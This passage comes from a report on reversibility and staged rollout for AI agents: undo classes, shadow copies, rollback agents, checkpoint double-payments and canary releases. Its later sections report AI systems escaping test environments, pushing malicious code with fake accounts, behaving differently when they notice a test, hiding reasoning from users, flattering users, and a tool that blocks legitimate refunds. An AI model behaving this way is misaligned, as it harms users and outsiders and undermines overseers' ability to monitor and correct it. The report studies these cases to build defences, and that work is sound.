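| R2, compensable | a known further action, at a limited cost | book a courier who charges $5 for cancelling | ask, or stay within an agreed budget |
| R3, hard to recover | another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | change who can log in to the admin page | ask every time |
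| R4, irreversible | impossible | send a customer's address to a stranger | never without explicit permission |

An action belongs in R1 only if it meets three conditions:

- The system has a full record of the earlier state.
- The agent can put that state back without anyone's help.
- Nobody outside has seen the changed state, received it or acted on it.

The coat that sold for $8 would fail the third condition even if the agent could restore every old price from the shop's logs, because shoppers had already bought it.

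Waghmare and Sufi rated 536 tools that agents can call through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI models to other software. They put the 333 tools that only read information in R0, and 115 tools (21.5% of the total) in R4. Of the 203 tools that change something, 57% are in R4. These percentages describe the available tools, not how often agents use them.

A tool's class can depend on how the agent uses it, since a tool that runs database commands can look up one order or delete every order. The classifier therefore starts by classifying each tool by the worst thing it can do, and lowers the class only for narrowly defined safe uses. It treats an unknown tool as R4.

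MCP lets a tool's maker label it as read-only or destructive, but has no label for compensable actions. Waghmare and Sufi were able to compare these labels with their own ratings for 481 tools, and found that they differed for 118. In 20 of those cases, the labels would have let an agent act without asking where the ratings required approval, and in 41 the reverse was true.

The ratings are uncertain. Sufi reviewed a sample of 148 and agreed with only 75. He chose a higher class for 67 tools and a lower one for six. The sample included all 31 tools in R1, but he put only two tools in that class. If he is right, agents can safely change very little without asking. His review isn't independent evidence, though, because he is one of the two researchers and approved most of his ratings in batches after an AI model had proposed them.

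The classes also did not reduce the number of interruptions. Waghmare and Sufi applied their rules to recordings of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, doing customer-service and office tasks. In 1,209 harmless runs, their system would have asked for approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 under a simple rule of asking before every change. About 85% of the 770 harmless runs in which the agent succeeded would have included at least one request. Saving a copy of a file before each edit, so that the edit counts as R1, removed one request.

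Their system did better in runs where someone had planted malicious instructions for the agent to find. The researchers could identify the harmful action in 29 of these runs. Their system would have stopped the agent to ask in all 29, and the simple rule in 18. The difference comes entirely from the system treating a visit to a web page as a possible leak, since an agent can put private data in the address it requests. Nobody reran the tasks with the system switched on, so these figures don't show how much harm it would prevent.

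Waghmare and Sufi also tested whether actions were as reversible as they seemed. In one test, an agent made a mistaken edit to a file and a colleague then edited another paragraph. Restoring the whole file removed the mistake but also erased the colleague's work every time. A merge that compared the versions kept the colleague's edit, and left the file for a person to sort out if both had changed the same line. In another test, reopening a closed browser tab brought back unsaved text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and none of the three recovered text from a richer editor.

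### Holding a whole task in a queue

Actions that are harmless individually can cause harm together. Suppose an agent investigates an outage by reading the server logs, summarizing them and posting the summary in the team's chat. Each step is normal, but if the logs contain a password, the summary may reveal it to everyone in the chat.

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, describe a system that waits until the end of a task and checks all its effects together. It works as follows:

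1. Cordon intercepts each tool call before it takes effect and assigns it to the current task.
2. It applies changes to files in a *shadow copy*. The agent sees its own edits when it reads the files again, but nobody else does.
3. It puts messages and other outward effects in a queue called the *effect outbox*, with their destinations and contents.
4. It records which results each action relied on. A summary of a log that contains a password stays marked as sensitive, even if it words things differently.
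5. It checks the shadow copy, the queue and these records against the user's request, the agent's permissions and the company's rules. It may ask a person to approve one particular action.
6. If the task passes, Cordon copies the changes to the real files and releases the queue. Otherwise it discards both.

The researchers built 45 tasks that each led the agent to do something harmful, such as leaking a password or deleting many files. Without protection, the agent caused the harm in all 45. Cordon prevented it in every task, while simplified versions of existing defences, such as filters on outgoing text, prevented it in 14, detected it too late in five and missed it in 26.

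In one case, an agent ran a clean-up command in a folder where it had permission to work. A defence that checked only the location allowed the command. Cordon counted the files waiting for deletion in the shadow copy and cancelled the task because there were more than its limit allowed. A similar limit would have helped Cloudflare when its clean-up job withdrew customers' address prefixes.

The perfect score is less impressive because the researchers designed the tasks around the kind of harm that Cordon is designed to detect. Results on two benchmarks of ordinary tasks suggest that Cordon doesn't hinder the agent. On one, the agent scored 87.5% without Cordon and 90% with it, and on the other it scored 100% both times.

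On the 45 risky tasks, the average time rose from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds when a person approved all of Cordon's requests, about one per task. When every request was refused, the average fell to 23.6 seconds because the agent stopped early. The shorter time therefore can't be used to estimate Cordon's effect on harmless tasks, which have to run to the end.

Discarding the shadow copy took about four milliseconds, and the agent could continue its work afterwards in all 15 trials. It could never continue after the `restore` command of Git, a tool that tracks versions of files, because the command left behind files the agent had created. Adding a clean-up command made 12 of the 15 trials succeed. The other three failed because Git doesn't restore all of a file's permissions.

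Cordon can hold only the effects it recognizes. If a plug-in contacts an outside service in a way Cordon doesn't recognize, Cordon has to either block the request or let it through with no way to undo the result. Queuing also doesn't suit actions whose results the agent needs before it can continue. For example, the shop's agent can't print a courier's booking number on a label while the booking is still in the queue.

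### Undoing repairs that make things worse

An agent that repairs a broken service can't wait in this way, because it has to change the live system to find out whether a repair works. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, let their agents try repairs on the condition that they can undo them. One agent detects a failure, another diagnoses it, a third attempts a repair, and a fourth undoes the attempt if it fails. STRATUS measures how bad the situation is with a single number:

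**severity = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service agreements + w₃ × unhealthy machines**

The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are positive numbers that set how much each problem counts. If the whole system is down, the severity is infinite. Each attempt follows the same steps:

1. STRATUS locks the system so that no other agent can change it, and records its current state.
2. The repair agent runs up to 20 commands. Before each change, STRATUS saves the affected part of the system on a *stack*, a list in which the newest entry is on top.
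3. STRATUS calculates the severity again. If it is no higher than before, the changes stay.
4. If the severity has risen, the undo agent takes entries off the stack one by one and restores them, starting with the newest.

In one example, the severity starts at 15. The agent stops the running copies of a program, which raises the severity to 24, then installs a faulty version and starts the copies again, which raises it to 30. STRATUS undoes all of these changes, and the severity returns to 15. With a good version, the severity might rise from 15 to 22 and then fall to 11, and the repair would stay. The rule allows a repair to temporarily raise the severity, as many repairs do. The researchers describe these intermediate states as hidden because the other agents don't see them, but customers would still notice them.

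STRATUS rejects commands it can't undo, or replaces them with ones it can. When an agent tries to delete a file, for instance, STRATUS moves the file to a backup disk instead.

The researchers tested STRATUS on 13 simulated failures, using the GPT-4o model, and compared it with two restricted versions of itself.

| Version | Failures repaired | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt only | 2 of 13 | 73 seconds |
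| Several attempts, without undoing failed ones | 3 of 13 | 1,222 seconds |
| Several attempts, undoing failed ones | 9 of 13 | 812 seconds |

Retrying helped very little unless STRATUS first undid the failed attempt, since each one left the system harder to repair. Newer models would probably repair more failures at the first attempt, so the success rates matter less than the difference that undoing made. On another set of 18 failures, STRATUS repaired nine (50%), compared with about 9% for the best rival agent. But in eight cases it relied on a quirk of the test: restarting a program made the fault disappear, which wouldn't happen with a wrong setting or a broken disk.

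Chen, Pan and colleagues prove that the severity never ends higher than it started, but their proof assumes that every undo is perfect, which they admit is hard to achieve for a program's own data and for anything outside the system. The rule also detects only the kinds of harm that the severity measures. Atlassian's script deleted 883 customer sites without setting off an alarm. A repair that did the same might not raise the measured severity, in which case STRATUS would keep the changes.

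The lock is another limitation because it lets only one agent make changes at a time. Companies that want several agents to work at once need a way to undo one agent's changes without affecting the others'. Users of the coding tool Cursor have complained that undoing one agent's work also reverted unrelated agents' work. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) suggests labelling every change with the task it belongs to. To cancel a task, the system would restore a saved version wherever one exists and take a compensating action elsewhere. The paper leaves open when to roll back and when to let the agent repair its half-finished work.

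STRATUS has been tested only on benchmarks. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* lists other agents that already help run live services. One of them cut the time to find the cause of a failure by about 26% over a year and more than 3,000 incidents. But in every case the figures come from the company that built the agent, and nobody has independently reproduced them.

### Looking for a way back before acting

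Before taking an action, an agent could also check that it can be reversed. In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) had experts write down which other action would reverse each tool's action, and how completely. A perfect reversal scores 1, and one with a cost, such as a cancellation fee, scores a little over 0.8. An action that can't be reversed, or that affects the outside world, scores 0.

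Before the agent makes a change, POLAR searches this list for a sequence of steps that would undo it. The sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step. If one step scores 1 and another 0.81, the sequence scores 0.81 and passes the threshold of 0.80. If a third step scores 0, so does the sequence, and POLAR refuses the action. POLAR never tries out the sequence, so a pass means only that the change should be reversible.

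The researchers tested six AI models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a phone company, and scored each from 0 to 1 for completing tasks correctly. On the airline tasks, POLAR raised the scores of the four weaker models by 0.11 to 0.18 and lowered those of the two strongest. On the shop tasks, it lowered the scores of five of the six models, in one case by 0.24. POLAR raised scores in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and company.

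The shop's results were poor partly because POLAR often blocked customers from returning goods. It did so 150 times with one model alone, because a return affects the outside world. Many of those customers were probably entitled to their refunds, even though a refund can't be undone.

Even the improvement with the airline may have little to do with looking for a way to undo each action. When the researchers removed every inverse that applied to the airline, POLAR blocked almost all changes, and the tested model's score rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version. Weak agents may make so many mistakes that blocking almost all their changes improves the result.

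### Why restoring an agent can repeat a payment

Many programs that run agents regularly save a *checkpoint*, a copy of the agent's memory that it can return to after a crash. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, show how this can cause a payment to go out twice:

1. The program saves a checkpoint.
2. The agent makes up a reference number and pays Bob $500. The bank records the number so that it can recognize a repeated request.
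3. Another tool sends back a garbled reply, and the agent crashes.
4. The program restores the checkpoint, in which the agent has not yet paid Bob.
5. The agent pays again with a new reference number, so the bank treats it as a new payment.

Restoring the checkpoint resets the agent's memory but does not undo anything the bank has already done. An ordinary program has the same problem, but it normally sends the identical request again, and the bank ignores the duplicate. An AI model writes the request afresh, and the new version may contain a different number, so the bank may treat it as a new request. This can happen even with the most predictable settings, because tiny rounding differences in the hardware can change the model's output.

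Zheng and colleagues ran an agent ten times, restoring it each time after it had made a payment, and it always paid again. It never paid twice in ten runs without a restore. This was a small test with one model and a simulated bank, and the researchers placed each checkpoint just before the payment. But they also found reports of problems with outside effects for all 12 of the agent programs they surveyed, mostly repeated actions such as emails sent twice or duplicate charges.

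A dishonest payee who controls one of the agent's tools could cause the crash on purpose. A dishonest employee could exploit restoring to reuse an approval. Suppose a manager approves the deletion of Alice's data, and the agent receives a single-use code for it. After the deletion, the employee restores the agent to its state before it used the code and tells it to delete Bob's data instead. In the test, this worked both times when the server checked only that the code was genuine. When the server kept a list of used codes, it rejected every attempt.

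The proposed remedy, ACRFence, records each irreversible action outside the agent's memory. After a restore, a second AI model compares the agent's new request with the record. If the request means the same thing, ACRFence returns the earlier answer without repeating the action. If it differs, for example because the recipient has changed, ACRFence blocks it until someone confirms that it is a new action. The researchers hadn't built ACRFence when they published the idea, and the second model could make mistakes. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) extends this work by measuring how five agent programs behave when they resume, and it provides a fix for the part that saves checkpoints.

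*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoids part of the problem by restoring the agent's files together with its memory and taking the results of earlier steps from a log instead of running them again. A payment made before the checkpoint therefore doesn't go out twice, but one made afterward can't be undone, and the agent might repeat it. The agent does write a summary of the failed attempt to use after it is restored, which would help if the summary mentioned the payment.

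### An agent handles a refund

Suppose a customer returns an $80 coat, and the online shop's agent has to read the order, edit the record, pay the refund and email her. The shop could classify the steps like this:

| Step | Class | If it is wrong | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the order | R0 | nothing to undo | immediately |
| Mark the order "refund pending" | R1 | restore the old status | immediately, but only staff can see it |
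| Pay $80 to the customer's card | R3 | ask the recipient or a bank to return it | after the next review, at 10:00 or 15:00 on a working day |
| Email the customer | R4 | send a correction | after the payment company confirms the refund |

The edit is in R1 only while customers can't see it and the shop has the old status saved. The shop should restore that status only if nobody has changed the order since the edit.

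The email is harder to classify. Waghmare and Sufi put any message to an outsider in R4, because nobody can make the recipient forget it. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, consider a sent email compensable, because the sender can follow it with a correction. A correction is enough if the email gives the wrong amount, but not if it reveals another customer's address. The shop can reduce this risk by having ordinary code fill in a standard email with the details from the order, so that the agent writes none of it.

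The email comes last because it would be untrue if the payment failed. The payment comes as late as possible because it is the hardest step to undo once the money has left. In a saga, the steps that are easy to compensate come first for the same reason.

It also lets the customer change her mind. If she decides at noon that she wants the coat in another size, the shop can remove the payment from the queue and restore the order's status. Zhai and colleagues tested agents that received new instructions mid-task. Returning to just before the first step that conflicted with the new instructions gave results about as good as starting again, and discarded only about a fifteenth as much finished work.

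Asking a person to approve each refund would be safest, but it takes a lot of time. If the shop has 200 refunds a day and each takes a minute to check, that is more than three hours of work, and after the first hundred the reviewer may stop reading. The shop can instead let ordinary code reject any refund that:

- is larger than what the customer paid
- goes to a different card from the one she used
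- is for an order that the shop has already refunded
- is for goods that the warehouse hasn't received.

A person then reviews the remaining refunds twice a day in a list with unusual ones at the top, and compares the total with a normal day's. Refunds above a certain amount, such as $300, still need individual approval.

Suppose that at 10:00, just after the morning review, a fault in the warehouse's records makes the agent start refunding goods that were never returned. At 20 wrong refunds an hour, each for $80, the shop would lose $8,000 by 15:00 if it paid immediately. With the queue, it has paid none of them when the reviewer sees 100 more refunds than usual. If the reviewer misses this, the queue has only delayed the loss. Customers who are owed refunds wait a few hours longer, or until Monday if they ask on a Friday evening, but this matters little if their banks take several days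 to show the money anyway.

The shop also has to make sure that a restored agent doesn't pay twice. Ordinary code should create the payment's reference number from the order, for example `refund-5120-1` for the first refund on order 5120. The number then stays the same each time the agent repeats the request, so the payment company can recognize the duplicate. The email needs a similar record so that the customer doesn't get it twice.

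The shop can test all this by stopping the agent partway through a refund, such as after the payment company has accepted it but before the agent has received the reply. *UndoBench* (2026) tests agents in a similar way, with 36 faults that occur at different points before and after a change to an outside system. It scores recovery separately from ordinary skill, because an agent that handles every normal refund correctly may still make mistakes when it can't determine whether it has already paid.

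## Where staged rollout fits AI actions and where it does not

The online shop can apply staged rollout to its refund agent in two ways. It can give a new version of the agent to a few customers first, as it would with a new checkout page. A change to the agent's model, written instructions, stored memory or tools makes a new version, since any of these can change what the agent does. The shop can also stage the agent's actions, for example by letting it pay 100 refunds before it pays 10,000.

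### Staging a new version of an agent

Suppose the shop moves its refund agent to a newer model. It could introduce the new version like this:

| Stage | What the new version does | What the shop learns |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | gets copies of real requests and proposes refunds that nobody pays | how often it disagrees with the current version |
| Limited traffic | handles 1% of requests, and a person approves every refund | whether reviewers reject more of its refunds than before |
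| Limited permissions | handles 10% and pays refunds of up to $50 on its own | whether complaints and wrong payments increase |
| Wider release | handles all requests with the usual permissions | whether rarer faults appear |

Shadow running puts no customer at risk, but it tests little beyond the agent's first step. If the new version asks for a photo of a damaged coat, the customer never gets the message, so the shop can't see how the agent would handle her reply.

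*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* proposes similar stages for updates that an agent makes to itself, such as rewriting its own instructions after a run of complaints. The company freezes the update, tests it on new cases and then runs it as a canary. It keeps the update only if the canary meets criteria set in advance. The canary can limit which customers, tools and data the updated agent can reach, as well as its share of requests, number of tool calls, running time and budget. Splitting the traffic may be enough for an agent that only summarizes documents. Under the proposal, shadow running or human approval is preferable for an agent that edits records or triggers outside processes. The agent must not change itself during the canary, because engineers would then be watching a different version from the one that passed the tests.

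The proposal compares each update with the current version to see whether it is an improvement, and with a fixed older version to check that nothing important has got worse. If each of 20 updates makes refund decisions half a percentage point less accurate, each looks harmless compared with the previous version, but together they lower accuracy by ten percentage points.

The program that scores the updates can also be wrong. The proposal includes a simulation of 3,000 campaigns, each with ten invented updates, about half of them harmful. A harmful update lowered the true score by 0.10, and the rule required a gain of at least 0.05. When the scoring program rated updates 0.25 too high, a harmful one appeared to gain 0.15 and passed. Without a separate check on the scoring, the rule accepted at least one harmful update in 2,997 of the 3,000 campaigns. Only about three campaigns would have contained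 no harmful updates by chance, so the rule failed in almost every campaign that had one.

With the check, the rule accepted no harmful updates, but it needed a lot of data. With 5,000 cases to test each update and 5,000 to check the scoring, it accepted only 53% of the good updates even when the scoring was accurate. With 20,000 of each, it accepted them all. At 200 refunds a day, the shop would need 200 days to collect those 40,000 cases, so it would have to settle for detecting larger changes. Nobody has tried the method on a real agent.

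According to the proposal, restoring an earlier configuration does not reverse what the agent has already done outside the system. If the canary issues 40 wrong refunds, returning to the old version prevents more, but the shop still has to ask 40 people to return the money.

### The GPT-4o rollback of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, after the update had passed its tests and a small trial. The update made the model *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

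Before the release, OpenAI ran several kinds of check:

- Automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy.
- Safety tests looked mostly for direct harm by malicious users.
- In an A/B test, which compares two versions on real users, the small group with the new version seemed to like it.
- Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy.

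OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the positive numbers. It chose the numbers and has since called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test was poorly suited to finding this fault because it judged the update by users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which were also part of the model's training. A model that had learned to please people would do well on such a test. A canary for a new checkout page rarely has this problem, because the page isn't trained to lower the error count used to judge it.

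| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | the rollout begins |
| Friday 25 April | the rollout is complete |
| Sunday 27 April | OpenAI concludes that the model is misbehaving, and changes its standing instructions late that night |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI starts a full rollback, which takes about 24 hours |

The change to the standing instructions, known as the *system prompt*, worked like a feature flag in that it quickly reduced the harm without replacing the model. OpenAI says the full rollback took a day because the company had to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems.

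If OpenAI had kept the update at 1% of users over the weekend, about 5 million people would have received it instead of 500 million. But a longer trial would have helped only if OpenAI had checked more than whether users liked the answers. The rollback also couldn't undo what people had already done on the model's advice.

OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy and promised to block releases over behaviour problems even when the metrics look good. It also planned an optional early trial for volunteers, who may notice more problems than ordinary users but won't be typical of them. Willison (2025), who had criticized OpenAI's first explanation as thin, compared the second to a good outage post-mortem.

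### OpenAI's release gates and halt system

By November 2026, OpenAI was also expanding access in stages for models that could do damage even before release. In July, one of its research models had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes the safeguards the company has tightened since. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each new stage of access, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

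| Stage | Who uses the model | Main defences |
|---|---|---|
| Research | researchers, in isolated environments without live internet access | isolation and monitoring |
| Internal use | employees, for ordinary work | training the model to behave as intended, filters and monitoring |
| Public release | customers | the same training and filters, plus investigation of misuse afterwards |

These stages differ from Microsoft's rings in that the number of users is a poor measure of how much damage a model could do. An email update that Microsoft tries on its own staff reaches fewer people and does less harm if it fails. At OpenAI, a model first gets access to the internet, the company's chat system and its source code when employees start using it. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report from 日本時事新聞, says that OpenAI regards this step as a major change in risk.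 Research can also be larger in scale than normal public use, and OpenAI gives the example of 10,000 agents that it put to work together on the Navier–Stokes problem in the mathematics of fluids.

If something goes wrong during research, staff can use a central halt system. OpenAI's *Control Room* says the system stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It acts on the machines that run the models, so it works even if a researcher's own program has no stop function. If the halt system breaks down, the models' output stops too. Google's quota checks fail open instead, but a model running without a working halt system could do much more harm than a customer without a quota.

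A halt comes only after someone has found the problem and decided to act. On 20 September, an agent in training used a configuration error to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but it took another two and a half hours for anyone to stop the job. Saving the full 35 seconds would have made almost no difference. OpenAI now pauses such jobs automatically if a model reaches the internet. Even 35 seconds can be too long when a single action does the harm. At PocketOS, an agent deleted the company's database with one request.

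OpenAI has used these controls even when they delayed its own work. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October after the September incident, and it held back GPT-6.1 Astra and other models when they needed more time to meet its standards. It doesn't claim to prevent every escape. On the day OpenAI published the document, California announced a lawsuit over at least 80 alleged escapes from the company's test environments, EconoTimes reports.

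OpenAI also wants structured safety documents before it continues any frontier training that uses trial and error. Ideally, these would be *safety cases*, which are evidence-based arguments about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes this as a goal OpenAI is working towards, and notes that such arguments are harder to make rigorous for AI than in those fields.

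### Ten thousand refunds and one contract

Staging works best when the agent has many similar actions to take. Suppose the shop owes 10,000 customers $80 each for a faulty batch of coats. The agent could pay 300 refunds ($24,000), and an employee could check all 300 before the agent paid the other $776,000.

If all 300 are right, the failure rate could still be as high as 1%, by the rule of three. At that rate, the agent would get about 97 of the remaining 9,700 refunds wrong, at a cost of up to $7,800. The shop may accept that risk, or it could check another 700 and, if those are also right, lower the limit to 0.3%.

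Suppose the agent negotiates a three-year, $2 million contract with a courier. It can't sign 1% of the contract first to test the result. A public statement is no easier to stage. The shop could show an apology for the faulty coats to 1% of its website's visitors, but any of them could post a screenshot for everyone to see.

The 300 good refunds don't show whether the agent would notice a clause that automatically renews the courier contract, because the rule of three applies only to more actions of the same kind. The shop also couldn't wait for enough evidence about contracts, since it would need 30 years to collect 300 if it signs ten a year.

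An agent can also go through a long canary without using its ability to sign a contract, just as Google's faulty quota check reached every region without running. If one in 5,000 of the agent's actions signs a contract, a canary of 300 actions has about a 6% chance of including one.

### Slow harm, unusual cases and lost starting points

Even refunds can go wrong in ways that a canary misses. A customer who doesn't get her money will probably complain within days, but one who gets $80 too much may never mention it. If the shop judges agents by the number of complaints, an agent that pays too readily will look better than one that pays correctly. To catch these errors, the shop has to compare a sample of refunds with the warehouse's records.

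In other tasks, the harm takes much longer to appear. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) gives the example of a bank that lets an agent approve loans. A bad borrower may make every payment for a year before defaulting, and by then the agent may be handling all of the bank's applications. A bake time of a few days would reveal badly formed paperwork but very few bad loans.

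Agents that fix software problems often take more than 40 steps, and Huo and colleagues warn that an early misunderstanding may not become visible until the end. A canary that stops after each agent has worked for ten minutes could therefore miss the damage. Engineers need to let tasks finish and check the recorded steps as well as the results.

A representative sample is harder to choose for an agent than for a checkout page, because customers can write anything to an agent, while the page offers a fixed set of buttons. A dishonest customer may invent a message that persuades the agent to pay, then share the wording online. Such messages might become common a week after a canary that included none of them.

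An agent may also respond differently to the same message each time. If it mishandles a certain request one time in ten, ten independent trials will still miss the fault 35% of the time. Huo and colleagues find no widely accepted measure of how much testing an agent needs, so teams decide for themselves.

A canary release also depends on engineers being able to restore a good earlier state. When a new version is faulty, they can often return to the previous one, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. But they may also have to restore the agent's earlier memory. If the faulty version saved a note that customers don't need to return goods before getting a refund, the old version could read the note and repeat the mistake.

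Actions are harder to reverse. Once the shop signs the courier contract, it can leave only with the courier's consent or a legal right to do so. It may also have turned down a better offer that is no longer open. An agent should never take such actions without permission, however well the canary went.

### Agents that notice a test

An AI model may detect a test and change its behaviour, whereas ordinary software does this only if someone programs it to.

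During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) replayed the scenario with newer Claude models and published the results in October (AISI, 2026). The newer models attacked less often, but more often said that they were being tested. They may have become safer, or they may have behaved better because they recognized the test. AISI and Anthropic disagree about which explains the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

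Other evidence suggests that models are recognising tests more often. Anthropic examined the internal workings of Claude Mythos 5.2 during automated behaviour tests and found that in 43% of the transcripts, the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. However, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that Anthropic says little about whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much. A company therefore can't use the 43% figure to decide how far to discount a good test result.

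The opposite mistake is dangerous too. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 often decided, for invalid reasons, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said attacking would harm real people. An agent like this could treat real customers as part of a test. The researchers recommend counting bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model says it believes it is in a simulation.

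In a canary release of an AI agent, a bad result should count for more than a good one. A shop should stop the rollout if its agent pays a fraudulent refund during the trial, however the agent explains its decision. The shop learns less from a trial with no fraudulent refunds than it would from the same result with ordinary software.

A canary with real customers is still better than a laboratory test, because the agent has fewer clues that it is being tested. Shadow running provides more clues, since the agent may notice that its refunds never go through. The shop can remove some clues by keeping the word "canary" out of file names and instructions. It can also continue the same monitoring after the full release, so the agent has no obvious moment to start behaving differently.

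### How much of an agent's work can be staged

The case for using staged rollout with AI agents is that canaries work well when actions are frequent and small, as most agent actions probably are. The shop's agent might look up thousands of orders a day, answer hundreds of questions and pay 200 refunds. Agents are also easier to study than employees in some ways, because the shop can give the same request to two versions of an agent and record every tool call they make.

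The case against staged rollout is that a few rare actions can do most of the harm. Suppose a shop's AI agent issues 200 refunds a day at $80 each, or about $5.8 million a year. If 1% of the refunds are wrong, the shop loses up to $58,000 a year. If the agent signs one bad courier contract, leaving it could cost $500,000, more than eight years of wrong refunds.

Both arguments are right, because staged rollout can cover more than 99% of an agent's actions and still leave out most of the possible loss. Before relying on a canary, the shop should identify the largest single commitment the agent could make with its current permissions. If that is a $2 million contract, good results from refunds don't justify letting the agent sign it.

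### Controls for actions that happen once

A company can sometimes turn a large action into smaller ones. Instead of signing for three years, the shop could hire the courier for three months in one city. Three months of deliveries for all the shop's parcels would cost about $167,000 at the normal price, so if the courier charges 10% more for a short contract, the trial adds about $17,000. If leaving a bad three-year contract costs $500,000 and the trial would reveal the problem, the trial is worthwhile when the chance of a bad contract is above about 3%. A public statement is harder to divide, though the shop can announce what it already knows and leave promises about compensation until later.

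Delay helps when someone uses the time to check the action and can still cancel it. The shop could hold every contract for two working days so that the finance director and a lawyer can check it. But delay can do harm when the action is urgent, such as a warning that one of the shop's heaters can catch fire. For urgent cases, people at the shop can write and approve standard warnings in advance.

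Spending caps limit the loss even if nobody understands what the agent is doing. The agent might be allowed to spend $300 on one purchase and $2,000 in a day. Without the daily cap, it could split a $30,000 purchase into 100 orders of $300, either by mistake or to get round the limit. The payment system should enforce the caps, because an agent may ignore an instruction in its prompt. The caps also have to count future obligations, because a contract that costs nothing this month can still commit the shop to $2 million.

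If an action is too large for the cap and the shop can't divide it, a person has to approve it beforehand. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* similarly suggests stricter approval for changes that affect money, sensitive data or an agent's permission to act outside the company. Approval is most practical for these actions because they are rare. Reading ten contracts a year for three hours each takes 30 hours, far less than checking every refund.

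The person who approves the contract should read it instead of relying on the agent's summary. AISI compared Claude models' private reasoning with what they told users, in tests where a model continued sabotage it had already reasoned about. The two didn't match in 65% of these cases for Mythos Preview, compared with 5–8% for two earlier models. AISI doesn't know why. A courier contract is very different from a sabotage test, but a reviewer who sees only the summary couldn't notice a clause the agent left out.
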